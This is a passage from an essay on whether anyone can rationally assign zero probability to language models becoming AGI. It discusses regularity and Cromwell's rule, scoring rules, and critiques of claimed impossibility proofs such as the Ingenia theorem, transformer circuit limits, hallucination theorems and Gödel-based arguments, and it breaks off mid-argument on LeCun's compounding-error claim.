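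For the reason just derived, Lindley suggested leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind. One in a million is low enough to ignore in everyday life, but it still lets strong evidence correct a mistake. If the samples were a billion times as probable on a cheese moon as on a rocky one, the probability of a cheese moon would rise to 99.9 per cent.

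Philosophers discuss a similar principle called regularity, which says that a rational person gives credence zero only to what is impossible. They disagree about which sense of "impossible" to use. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* compares several. Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap meant logical impossibility, and David Lewis apparently meant falsehood in every possible world. Robert Stalnaker meant incompatibility with what the person knows.

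The logical version is too strict. Alan Hájek points out in *Staying Regular?* that logic alone doesn't rule out Clinton being the number 17, but it is rational to give that a probability of zero. It also seems rational to be certain that you exist, though your existence isn't a truth of logic. These exceptions rest on what words mean or on a person's immediate awareness of themselves, and neither can settle what a laboratory will build by 2040.

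Stalnaker's version of regularity looks more helpful to the sceptic. If someone knows that scaled-up models won't reach AGI, then AGI from such models is incompatible with what they know, so this version allows them to give it a probability of zero. Tang objects that even though we may well know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, our evidence could still be misleading, so we would go beyond it if we gave a collision a credence of exactly zero. A computer scientist may likewise know a great deal about why language models fail and still lack evidence that rules out every way of being wrong.

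The main defence of regularity is that it keeps people open-minded. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) quotes Lewis as writing that a person who breaks the rule would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Brian Skyrms made the same point by asking how a proposition with a prior probability of zero could ever come to have a different probability.

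### A bet that can lose and cannot win

Shimony, Kemeny and Skyrms also defended regularity with an argument that assumes credences guide betting. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in a claim should regard $30 as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Someone with a credence of zero in H should regard $0 as the fair price of a ticket on H. Suppose they give one away. If H is false, they gain nothing, and if H is true, they lose $100, so they have accepted a bet that they can lose but can't win.

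*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, calls this an "almost-Dutch Book". A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Here a loss is possible but not guaranteed, and accepting the bet never leaves you better off than refusing it.

The post also shows that people can commit themselves to a probability of zero without stating it. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.10 both to H, the claim for reading B, and to the matching claim for reading C, the extended model. C is true whenever B is, so the two credences can be equal only if this person gives zero probability to C being true and B false, which is the case where the added parts make the difference. They should then be willing to sell a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if C is true, and to buy one for $10 that pays $100 if B is true. If both claims are true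 or both are false, the bets cancel out. If C is true and B is false, the person loses $100, and they never gain anything. Someone who says that memory and tools "change nothing" can test this view by asking whether they would accept these bets.

Easwaran rejects the argument by weakening its first step. He accepts that a bet is favourable if its price is better than the person's credence implies, but says nothing about bets at exactly that price. In such a tie, a person can decide by noticing that one side of the bet might lose and can't win. They can then refuse to give the ticket away while keeping their credence of zero. This seems right, and it means the betting argument doesn't prove regularity.

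But even under Easwaran's weaker principle, selling the ticket at any price above $0 counts as favourable for someone who gives H a probability of zero. That person should therefore be pleased to sell, for one cent, a ticket that pays $10,000 if H is true. A seller breaks even at a credence of one in a million, so someone who hesitates may not really have a credence of zero.

Hesitating to bet doesn't prove that someone is uncertain, because some people dislike betting on anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The stakes of the bet also shouldn't be enormous. Timothy Williamson imagined a bet in which you accept a penny but are tortured if something you're certain of turns out to be false. Easwaran replies that this bet would also deter people whose credence was very close to 1, so it can't distinguish certainty from near-certainty.

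### Possible events that have probability zero

Hájek (2012), in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, argues that rationality does not require regularity. He rejects each of the usual defences of regularity and adds that it conflicts with how Bayesians analyse rational action. His best-known example is a dart with an infinitely fine point, thrown at random at a line one metre long.

The dart has a 0.1 chance of landing in the middle tenth of the line and a 0.001 chance of landing in the middle thousandth. The exact midpoint lies inside every such strip, however narrow, so its probability must be smaller than every positive number, which leaves only 0. The same reasoning gives every other point a probability of 0, yet the dart has to land on some point. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* observes that, on the standard theory, events with probability zero happen all the time.

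If every point on the line is equally likely, each must have probability zero, because probabilities must add up to 1. If each point had a probability of one in a million, a million and one points would have a total probability above 1. The same problem arises with any positive probability, however small, because a line has infinitely many points. In Easwaran's more realistic example, a physicist may be sure that a constant of nature lies within a certain interval, but must give probability zero to almost every exact value in it, even though one of those values is presumably correct.

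Lewis and Skyrms tried to preserve regularity by using infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that a consistent number system could include them. Each point on the line could then have an infinitesimal probability instead of zero.

Williamson replied with an argument about an infinite run of heads. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever, and call the probability that it always lands heads p. A second fair coin starts one second later. Its chance of always landing heads should also be p, since it is tossed in the same way. Its tosses coincide one for one with the first coin's remaining tosses, so the chance that those all land heads should be p too. The first coin always lands heads only if its first toss lands heads, with probability ½, and all the rest do as well.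 So p = ½ × p, and the only solution is p = 0. Infinitesimals don't help, because they obey the same arithmetic.

Critics of this argument include Howson (2017), who holds in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* that a corrected version refutes an assumption about shifting the sequence by one toss, and does not refute regularity. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* avoids that dispute by using a dartboard. One line runs from the centre to the edge, and an endless series of further lines follows, each at an angle of one radian (about 57 degrees) from the one before. No two lines coincide. Turning the whole pattern by one radian moves each line to where the next one was, which gives the old pattern without its first line. Regularity then requires the dart to have a lower probability of hitting the turned pattern, even though the two patterns differ only by a rotation and nobody aimed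 the dart.

Alexander Pruss proved a more general result that depends only on the number of possibilities. If we put all the possible outcomes in order and add up their probabilities along the way, and no outcome has probability zero, the running total rises at every step. There must therefore be at least as many different probability values as outcomes. But for any collection of values, including infinitesimals, mathematicians can describe a larger collection of outcomes, some of which must then have probability zero. Hájek compares the dispute to an arms race in which defenders of regularity keep adding numbers and critics keep adding possibilities, and he concludes from Pruss's theorem that the critics can always win.

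Easwaran thinks that introducing infinitesimals was a mistake. Mathematicians can prove that systems containing them exist but can't single out a particular one, and he argues that nothing about a physical person could settle which infinitesimal is their credence. In his view, a credence of zero doesn't have to mean "impossible", because a full description of someone's opinions also includes the set of possibilities they leave open. The midpoint of the line and a contradiction both have probability zero, but only the midpoint belongs to that set. *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) shows that four claims can't all be true, including that credences are ordinary numbers and that facts such as which possibilities someone leaves open can break ties between equal credences. Still, regularity faces serious problems as a requirement on every possible credence.

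### Whether infinity helps someone who says zero about AI

The critics have shown that a rational person can give probability zero to something possible. Their examples differ from H in important ways, so a sceptic about language models can't simply apply this result to H.

In the dart case, infinitely many equally likely points share a total probability of 1, so each point has probability zero, but any stretch of the line, however short, has a probability above zero. H is like a stretch of the line, because many different models, training runs and dates would make it true.

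A language model's weights have a finite number of possible settings, because computers store each weight with a limited number of digits. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each is one of 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion possibilities. The successful models therefore can't be dismissed as single points in an infinite space, each with a probability of zero. Even if developers picked settings at random, any successful model would have a positive, though extremely small, probability. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which moves the weights towards better performance. We need evidence, rather than a theorem about infinity, to judge how far it can move them.

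The cases also differ in what would count as evidence. Easwaran answers the charge of stubbornness by saying that a credence of zero can rise if the person learns something that also had probability zero. For example, someone who learns that the dart hit one of two exact points now has a credence of ½ in each. This requires a better definition of conditional probability than the usual one, which would divide by zero. He adds that if nobody could ever learn facts of that kind, it isn't stubborn to ignore them. Neither point applies to H. The evidence for H would be test scores and working systems, and any sceptic must give such evidence a probability above zero, if only because tests can be badly designed. Updating on that evidence by Bayes' theorem leaves a credence of zero in H at zero.

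Replacing zero with an infinitesimal would not help either, because multiplying infinitesimal odds by 1,000, or by any other ordinary number, leaves them infinitesimal. Easwaran makes this point against Lewis and Skyrms, whose infinitesimal credences are as hard to raise with ordinary evidence as a credence of zero.

In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021), Pruss says that the famous puzzles about endless coin tosses and perfectly continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice. Some related cases do, and he argues that scientists can handle them with ordinary probabilities chosen to preserve "enough" regularity.

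Cromwell's rule therefore still applies to a forecast such as H, even though regularity fails as a universal law. But it changes the probability very little. A sceptic who moves from zero to one in a billion has fully complied, and would then need nine independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of H, to reach 50 per cent. Only evidence about language models, or the chance that the sceptic's reasoning contains a mistake, can justify a higher starting probability.

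### When zero is only a rounded number

Someone who says "zero" may have rounded down from 2 per cent. Forecasters use scoring rules to measure how far a stated probability was from what happened, and these rules can show how much such rounding worsens a forecast.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the same penalty used in next-token prediction. For both, lower is better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true credence.

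Suppose the right figure for H is 2 per cent. If a forecaster states the probability q, the expected Brier score is

0.02 × (1 − q)² + 0.98 × q².

Stating 0.02 gives a score of 0.0196 and stating 0 gives 0.0200, so rounding to 0 raises the score by 0.0004. In general, the increase is the square of the rounding error, here 0.02². The logarithmic score gives a very different result.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Logarithmic score if H comes true |
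|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 3.9 |
| One in a thousand | 0.0200 | 0.139 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.0200 | 0.276 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0.0200 | infinite | infinite |

Forecasts of one in a thousand, one in a million and zero get almost the same Brier score. The logarithmic score, however, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, and no number of good forecasts can make up for that.

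The better scoring rule depends on how people will use the number. The Brier score is reasonable for someone who will be judged on their average score across a hundred forecasts. The logarithmic score is better if others intend to update the number later. After seeing the three results described earlier, a person who started with a credence of 2 per cent in H would move to about 95 per cent, while a colleague who started from the rounded figure of zero would stay at zero. Rounding to zero is also dangerous when the probability will be multiplied by something large. If H would cost a country $1 trillion that it could have saved by preparing, a 2 per cent chance of H represents an expected loss of $20 billion, and rounding that chance to zero leaves the loss out of the calculation.

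Rounding a small probability down to zero does no harm as long as you keep the original figure for later calculations. Someone who rounds down from 2 per cent still believes that H is possible, so the rounding can't support the claim that H is impossible.

### "Zero" as a way of speaking

People who say "there's no way I'll finish this tonight" mean that nobody should plan on it, not that no evidence could change their minds. Jensen Huang's "0%" for a crowd of AI agents building a company like Nvidia is easiest to understand this way, and LeCun's "absolutely no way" may be too. Applying Bayes' theorem to a remark made at a technology fair would be pedantic.

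On this interpretation, however, the speaker is claiming that something isn't worth doing, which depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of L if H came true. It is worth taking on average if the probability of H is greater than c/L. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion is therefore worth taking at any probability above one in a thousand. But an investor might need a probability of 30 per cent before a company's shares were worth buying at their present price. Someone who gives H a probability of 2 per cent could correctly tell the investor to forget about H, but would mislead a government considering the precaution by telling it the same thing.

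LeCun's remarks at Brown University were about investment, so "not worth planning for" is a natural reading of them. That reading makes his position much easier to defend, because the probability only has to be lower than investors require. But his conclusion then holds only for investors. Anyone who wants to apply it to safety rules or a choice of career would need to know what probability he had in mind.

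### Refusing to give any number

Others decline to give a probability because nobody has built AGI before and researchers disagree about what it would require, so they think any figure would be false precision. Hájek offers them some support by arguing that a person can rationally lack a credence in an event, for example when the event has no objective chance. He also cites philosophers who hold that people can't assign probabilities to their own free choices while they are still deciding, although onlookers can. The head of a laboratory who is considering whether to abandon language models might be in that position, but most people with opinions about H are onlookers.

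Some decisions can be made even when there is a gap in the probabilities. Hájek imagines a choice between nothing and a free ticket that pays $1 million if some event without a probability occurs. Taking the ticket is clearly better, because it can't leave you worse off. But with decisions that depend on H, either choice can turn out badly. A government that spends $1 billion on preparations will have wasted it if H is false, and one that spends nothing may suffer a far greater loss if H is true. Officials who refuse to estimate the probability still have to choose, and their choice will make sense only if the probability lies on one side of c/L.

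A gap, like a zero, prevents someone from learning from evidence with the usual updating formula. The formula needs a prior credence to work on, and someone with a gap has none. Hájek accepts this and takes it as a reason to replace the formula.

A range of credences is often a better way to express deep uncertainty. Someone might put their credence in H between one in a thousand and 30 per cent, and update both ends as evidence arrives. After one result with a likelihood ratio of 10, the range would run from 1 to 81 per cent, and after three such results, from 50 to 99.8 per cent. Philosophers dispute how to make decisions with such a range, and Easwaran mentions an argument by Adam Elga that no reasonable method exists. Even so, a range lets a person admit ignorance and still learn. It shouldn't start at exactly zero, because the lower end would then stay there whatever the evidence.

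Deep uncertainty is a poor reason for saying "never". Someone too uncertain to choose between a probability of 1 per cent and one of 30 per cent doesn't know enough to rule out both. They can decline to forecast whether language models will become AGI, but to be consistent they must then give up the claim that it won't happen as well as the claim that it will.

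## Testing the claimed proofs of impossibility

A credence of zero needs a valid proof that language models cannot become AGI. Such a proof isn't far-fetched, since computer science has many proofs of what no program can do. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty claimed limits that bear on AI. They found that some are too specific to apply widely and others depend on unstated assumptions.

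The assumptions matter because a theorem is about mathematical objects. To apply it to the systems that companies build, someone has to add a premise that connects the two. If the theorem and the premise together rule out AGI from language models, such AGI is possible only if the premise is false, so

P(AGI from language models) ≤ 1 − P(premise).

Someone who is 99 per cent sure of the premise of a valid impossibility proof should put the probability that today's large language models could become artificial general intelligence at 1 per cent or less, but the proof gives them no reason to put it at zero.

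The proofs also differ in how much they would rule out. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert. If no computer can compute what people do with language, or if using language isn't computation at all, every AI program will fall short. If computers could do it but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data, the problem affects only machines that learn. And if the limit is only that a transformer can't represent the necessary calculation, engineers can still change the design or add a part.

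### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious proof. It argues that building a system with human-like cognition is possible in principle but computationally intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n². If the work grows like 2ⁿ, the problem soon becomes impractical to solve as n increases. At n = 60, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is about a billion billion.

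Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They make the job as easy as they can by assuming that the engineer has perfect data, can use any learning method (even one not yet invented), and knows that a suitable program exists. They also accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation.

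Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour that a person might show in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. If there are 1,000 behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation, this rate is 1 per cent. The engineer's program only has to beat this rate by ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a power of 2, a success rate of 1.01 per cent would be enough. The learning method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program doesn't shrink too fast.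 According to the theorem, no tractable method can achieve even this.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string x with a single bit y, and promises that the examples are of one of two kinds. Either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given a standard assumption in the field. Now suppose that a fast method M could solve the engineer's problem. Anyone could then use M to solve the puzzle as follows:

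1. Treat each string x as a situation and the bit y as the human behaviour in it.
2. Run M on the examples to get a program.
3. Test this program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, then within a reasonable number of attempts M will almost certainly find a program that beats a coin toss. If no short program can beat a coin toss, M can't find one. The procedure would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

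Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one broad human capacity such as language or reasoning. They regard present systems as "decoys" that seem human only until someone tests them carefully. But they don't say success is impossible. An intractable search can still succeed by a lucky guess, so even as they interpret it, their theorem supports a tiny probability rather than zero.

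### Why the theorem does not cover human behaviour

The proof goes wrong when it treats the strings and bits of the puzzle as situations and human behaviours. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that M was supposed to learn how people behave, and nothing guarantees that it would also learn the patterns in Hirahara's puzzle. The contradiction follows only if M works on every set of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. The appendix to the proof does define M this way, as a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work of 1984.

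Every fast learning method fails on some pattern, but this doesn't imply that they all fail on human behaviour. Whether they do is still an open question. No known learning method can predict the output of a cryptographic hash function from examples, even though a short program computes it, because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly. Human behaviour has much more structure. For example, chess players follow the rules, so someone predicting a player's next move can rule out nearly every conceivable move.

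Guerzhoy also argues that the proof, if it worked, would rule out learning tasks that are known to be possible. The mathematics contains nothing specific to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The same reasoning would then show that no tractable method can learn to classify those photographs, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. A defender might say that they got lucky with an intractable problem, so Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also rule out learning a simpler task, telling bright images from dark ones by their average brightness.

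According to Guerzhoy, Van Rooij has suggested that it matters that the data in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to generate them efficiently. This condition is too weak to help, because it still allows data in which people mostly utter ungrammatical strings that no real person would produce. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, defends the same conclusion, arguing that existing systems can't have people's general abilities because developers made them in months or years, not millennia. But that argument works only if the theorem applies to human behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

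Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one. Someone might try to avoid this by choosing a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people with pen and paper can apparently carry out any algorithm, including some whose results nobody could predict from examples. But learning may become much easier if the examples include the written working, and deliberately removing the working makes the problem artificial. Besides, people may carry out only algorithms that somebody has already written down, in which case a model could learn from the descriptions.

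A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The 2012 network did well on photographs partly because its design was based on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Nobody has ruled out an equally suitable design for learning human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. This is hard to reconcile with what language models do. Their basic training task has the same form as the engineer's problem, with the beginning of a text as the situation and the next token a person wrote as the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random guessing is right once in 100,000 attempts, and even small models do thousands of times better. This performance doesn't refute the theorem, which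 concerns how the difficulty grows as n increases without limit. But a result about unlimited n implies little about situations of the size people face. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this objection to complexity arguments in general, on the grounds that these arguments mainly describe how fully general methods behave in the limit.

Another difficulty concerns the assumption behind Hirahara's result, roughly that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Most computer scientists believe it, though nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy observes that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either the conjecture is false or something extraordinarily improbable happened here. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had nothing to copy,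 whereas the engineer in their argument must match existing people. That reply is fair if the goal is human-likeness. But most definitions of AGI concern ability, and a system could meet them without behaving much like us, just as the best chess programs play unlike any human.

This shows that the theorem gives no reason to raise or lower one's credence. It doesn't show that a machine can learn everything people do, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

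### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some impossibility proofs about language models are correct but much narrower. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, chooses the next word by counting which words followed the last few in its training text. An n-gram model that uses only the last five digits can't add two 20-digit numbers, because it doesn't have all the digits it needs. Guerzhoy thinks critics who call today's models "stochastic parrots" are comparing them to n-gram models. The comparison fails in this respect because attention lets a transformer use information from anywhere in the text it is given.

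A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in one pass. Whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000, the information passes through the same few dozen layers before the next token comes out. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, provided that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. These circuits consist of simple gates, including ones that check whether enough of their inputs are on. A longer input may require more gates, but the number of gates along any path from input to output stays below a fixed limit.

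Suppose that five cups stand in a row, and the prompt contains a long list of instructions such as "swap the second cup with the fifth". The task is to say where each cup ends up. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the obvious method takes as many steps as there are swaps, and a fixed number of layers can't keep up as the list grows. Cleverer methods combine many swaps at once, but most experts think that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length. (They haven't proved it, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from a slightly larger class of problems called NC¹.)

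The difficulty disappears if the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, because each new line then requires only one easy change to the line before. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the power of a transformer depends on how many such steps it may take. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cup problem and many others like it. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the tractable problems, meaning those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

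People have a similar limit. Hardly anyone could say at a glance where the cups end up after 200 swaps, but most people could work it out with a pencil. So the TC⁰ result counts against a model that must answer immediately, but not against the reasoning models that developers now sell.

Sceptics can still correctly object that these results concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and that training might never find those weights. But this is an argument about what models can learn. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of sceptical arguments, when stated precisely, are about what models can learn from feasible amounts of data. No one has proved that such learning is impossible, so the question depends on evidence.

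### A related claim about agents

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) apply a similar idea to AI agents in *Hallucination Stations*. To process a prompt of N tokens, a transformer performs roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The Sikkas argue that a model can't carry out a task that needs more operations than this, so its answer must be wrong. They also argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks. Their examples include multiplying matrices and verifying that a delivery route is the shortest possible.

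Even for a single pass, counting operations doesn't show that matrix multiplication is out of reach. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the school method takes n³ multiplications, which is a million for n = 100. But a prompt that contains both matrices must hold 20,000 numbers, and 20,000 squared is 400 million.

A more important problem is that the limit of N² × d applies to one pass, and a model makes another pass for every token it writes. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of working does far more computation than one that answers immediately. The Sikkas reply that the number of tokens allowed for reasoning is much smaller than hard tasks require. That may well be true of a particular product, but developers choose the number and can raise it. An agent can also write a short program to multiply the matrices and run it on an ordinary computer, so the argument barely applies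 to reading C, the extended model. The Sikkas themselves mention systems that combine a language model with other components as a way forward.

Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest delivery route on every large map, and human planners work without one. An agent that can't guarantee the shortest route has the same limitation as the people whose work it would do.

### Proofs that false statements are inevitable

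Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must make some false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Their proof adapts a method that Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. They number all the models of some kind and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the tenth question as something that none of the first ten models gives, the correct answer to the eleventh as something that none of the first eleven gives, and so on. The tenth model is therefore wrong about the tenth question and every question after it, and every other model on the list is wrong infinitely often for the same reason.

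Xu and colleagues construct the "correct answers" in this proof from the models' own outputs so that each model fails, not from facts about chemistry or history. If a person's answers were computable, one could add that person to the list of models, and the proof would show that they hallucinate too.

An infinite number of errors can also be a negligible share of all answers. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. One reason this is possible is that very long questions are rare. For any fixed pattern of use, questions beyond some length make up less than a millionth of the total. A model that answered all the shorter ones correctly would be wrong less than once in a million times, even if it got every longer question wrong. But the number of shorter questions may be enormous,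 so this argument doesn't show that any company could collect enough data.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, show that a base model will make errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. A base model imitates its training text, but some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can say that it doesn't know. They argue that hallucination persists largely because tests give no credit for admitting ignorance and so reward guessing.

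No definition of AGI in use requires a system to be free of error. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the proficiency of a well-educated adult, and Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, but even these adults say false things. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that, in security, theorems of this logical kind rule out only guarantees of 100 per cent. How often a model errs, and whether it notices, matters a great deal for long tasks. LeCun argues that small errors must accumulate over a long answer. That argument depends on error rates, so supporting it takes measurements and not only a theorem that the rate is above zero.

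### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no computer can equal the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) presents it as a case against AGI. The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which applies to any set of axioms that a program can list, that implies no falsehoods and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Any such set has a Gödel sentence, a true statement of arithmetic that the axioms can't prove. If a machine M could prove everything a human mathematician can, it would still have a Gödel sentence that it couldn't prove. Lucas says that the mathematician can see that this sentence is true, and so can do something that M can't.

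The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician can see only that if M is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), then its Gödel sentence is true. M can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that M is consistent, and nobody could simply see this about a machine complicated enough to match a human mind. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which machine they are.

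Another reply is that Gödel's theorem limits only systems that never prove anything false. Mathematicians and language models both make mistakes and later correct them, so the theorem doesn't directly limit what either can come to believe. Turing made this point in 1947, well before Lucas wrote.

C. H. Whiteley showed how little the argument proves with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. This is no evidence that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else. Similarly, even if people could recognise one sentence as true and a machine couldn't, the machine might still do mathematics, medicine and law as well as people do.

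Guerzhoy notes that Penrose leaves open whether the mind is some kind of computational process that no ordinary computer can carry out. This makes Penrose's position harder to refute, but the position needs support from physics or neuroscience, which Gödel's theorem can't provide.

### The brain as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject every route to AGI by computer. They start from the premise that human intelligence is an ability of the nervous system, including the brain, which is a complex system. Such systems keep changing how they work, never settle into a steady state and respond differently in every context. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can write a mathematical model that predicts such a system adequately. Computers can only run mathematical models, so the two conclude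 that no computer can have human intelligence.

They are right that exact prediction is often hopeless. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months from now, because tiny differences in today's air will have grown too large by then. But their programs can simulate a realistic afternoon's weather for that time of year. Likewise, an artificial mind would have to say something sensible itself, which can usually be done in many ways, rather than predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday.

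The argument also assumes that a machine can equal human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Engineers didn't build language models by modelling the brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that language is itself the product of complex systems, and they argue in one chapter of their book that machines will not master it. ChatGPT came out about three months after the book. By March 2025, judges in five-minute chats were taking GPT-4.5 for a human more often than not. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that such a short chat is a poor test of mastery. But a proof of impossibility should imply that there is something specific machines can't do, and if its supporters can keep changing what that is, the proof gives no reason for a credence of zero.

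### What failed proofs do to the probability

None of these proofs justifies a credence of zero, but their failure is very weak evidence that language models will become AGI. Suppose there would be a 5 per cent chance that somebody had found a valid proof by now if AGI from language models were impossible. The absence of a proof would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which would raise a credence of 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

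The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to keep it low. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments he can state mathematically are far from provable, usually because cognitive science isn't precise enough about what people do. He also thinks that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do it before anyone proves that it is possible. Impossibility may be just as hard to prove, so a sceptic can be right about language models without a proof.

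### How to examine the next proof

More such proofs will appear, and most readers won't be able to check the mathematics. They can still ask which cases the theorem covers, whether the same reasoning would imply that people fail too, and whether it would rule out a task that machines already do.

These questions are useful for judging the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. One of the theorems states that all learning methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. That average covers every conceivable pattern equally, and in most of these patterns past examples give no clue to future ones. The real world is much more orderly, and as Brcic and Yampolskiy note, the theorem no longer holds once problems have more structure. It therefore doesn't show that no general learning machine can exist, as people sometimes think. If it ruled out general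 learning by machines, it would also rule it out for children, since they are learners too. And machines have already learned to recognise speech and translate between languages, which would be inexplicable if no learning method could do better than any other on real problems.

A sound proof can pass this test. For example, the proof that n-gram models can't add long numbers is about one kind of model and one task, which schoolchildren can do but no n-gram model has ever done.

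## Weighing the arguments that language models lack something essential

Since nobody has proved that AGI from language models is impossible, sceptics have to rely on evidence that these models lack an ability that general intelligence requires. LeCun named four such abilities on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024: understanding the physical world, remembering things for a long time, reasoning, and planning. He said that language models had none of them, or had them only in a very primitive form.

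A missing ability doesn't count equally against all three readings. If today's models lack it, reading A (the existing model) is false under any definition that requires it. The gap counts against reading B (the scaled-up model) only if it persists as developers add computation and data, and against reading C (the extended model) only if no added part can close it. LeCun listed these faults before reasoning models existed, so it also matters which of them remain.

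### Errors that build up over a long answer

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In his argument, e is the probability that any one token takes the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

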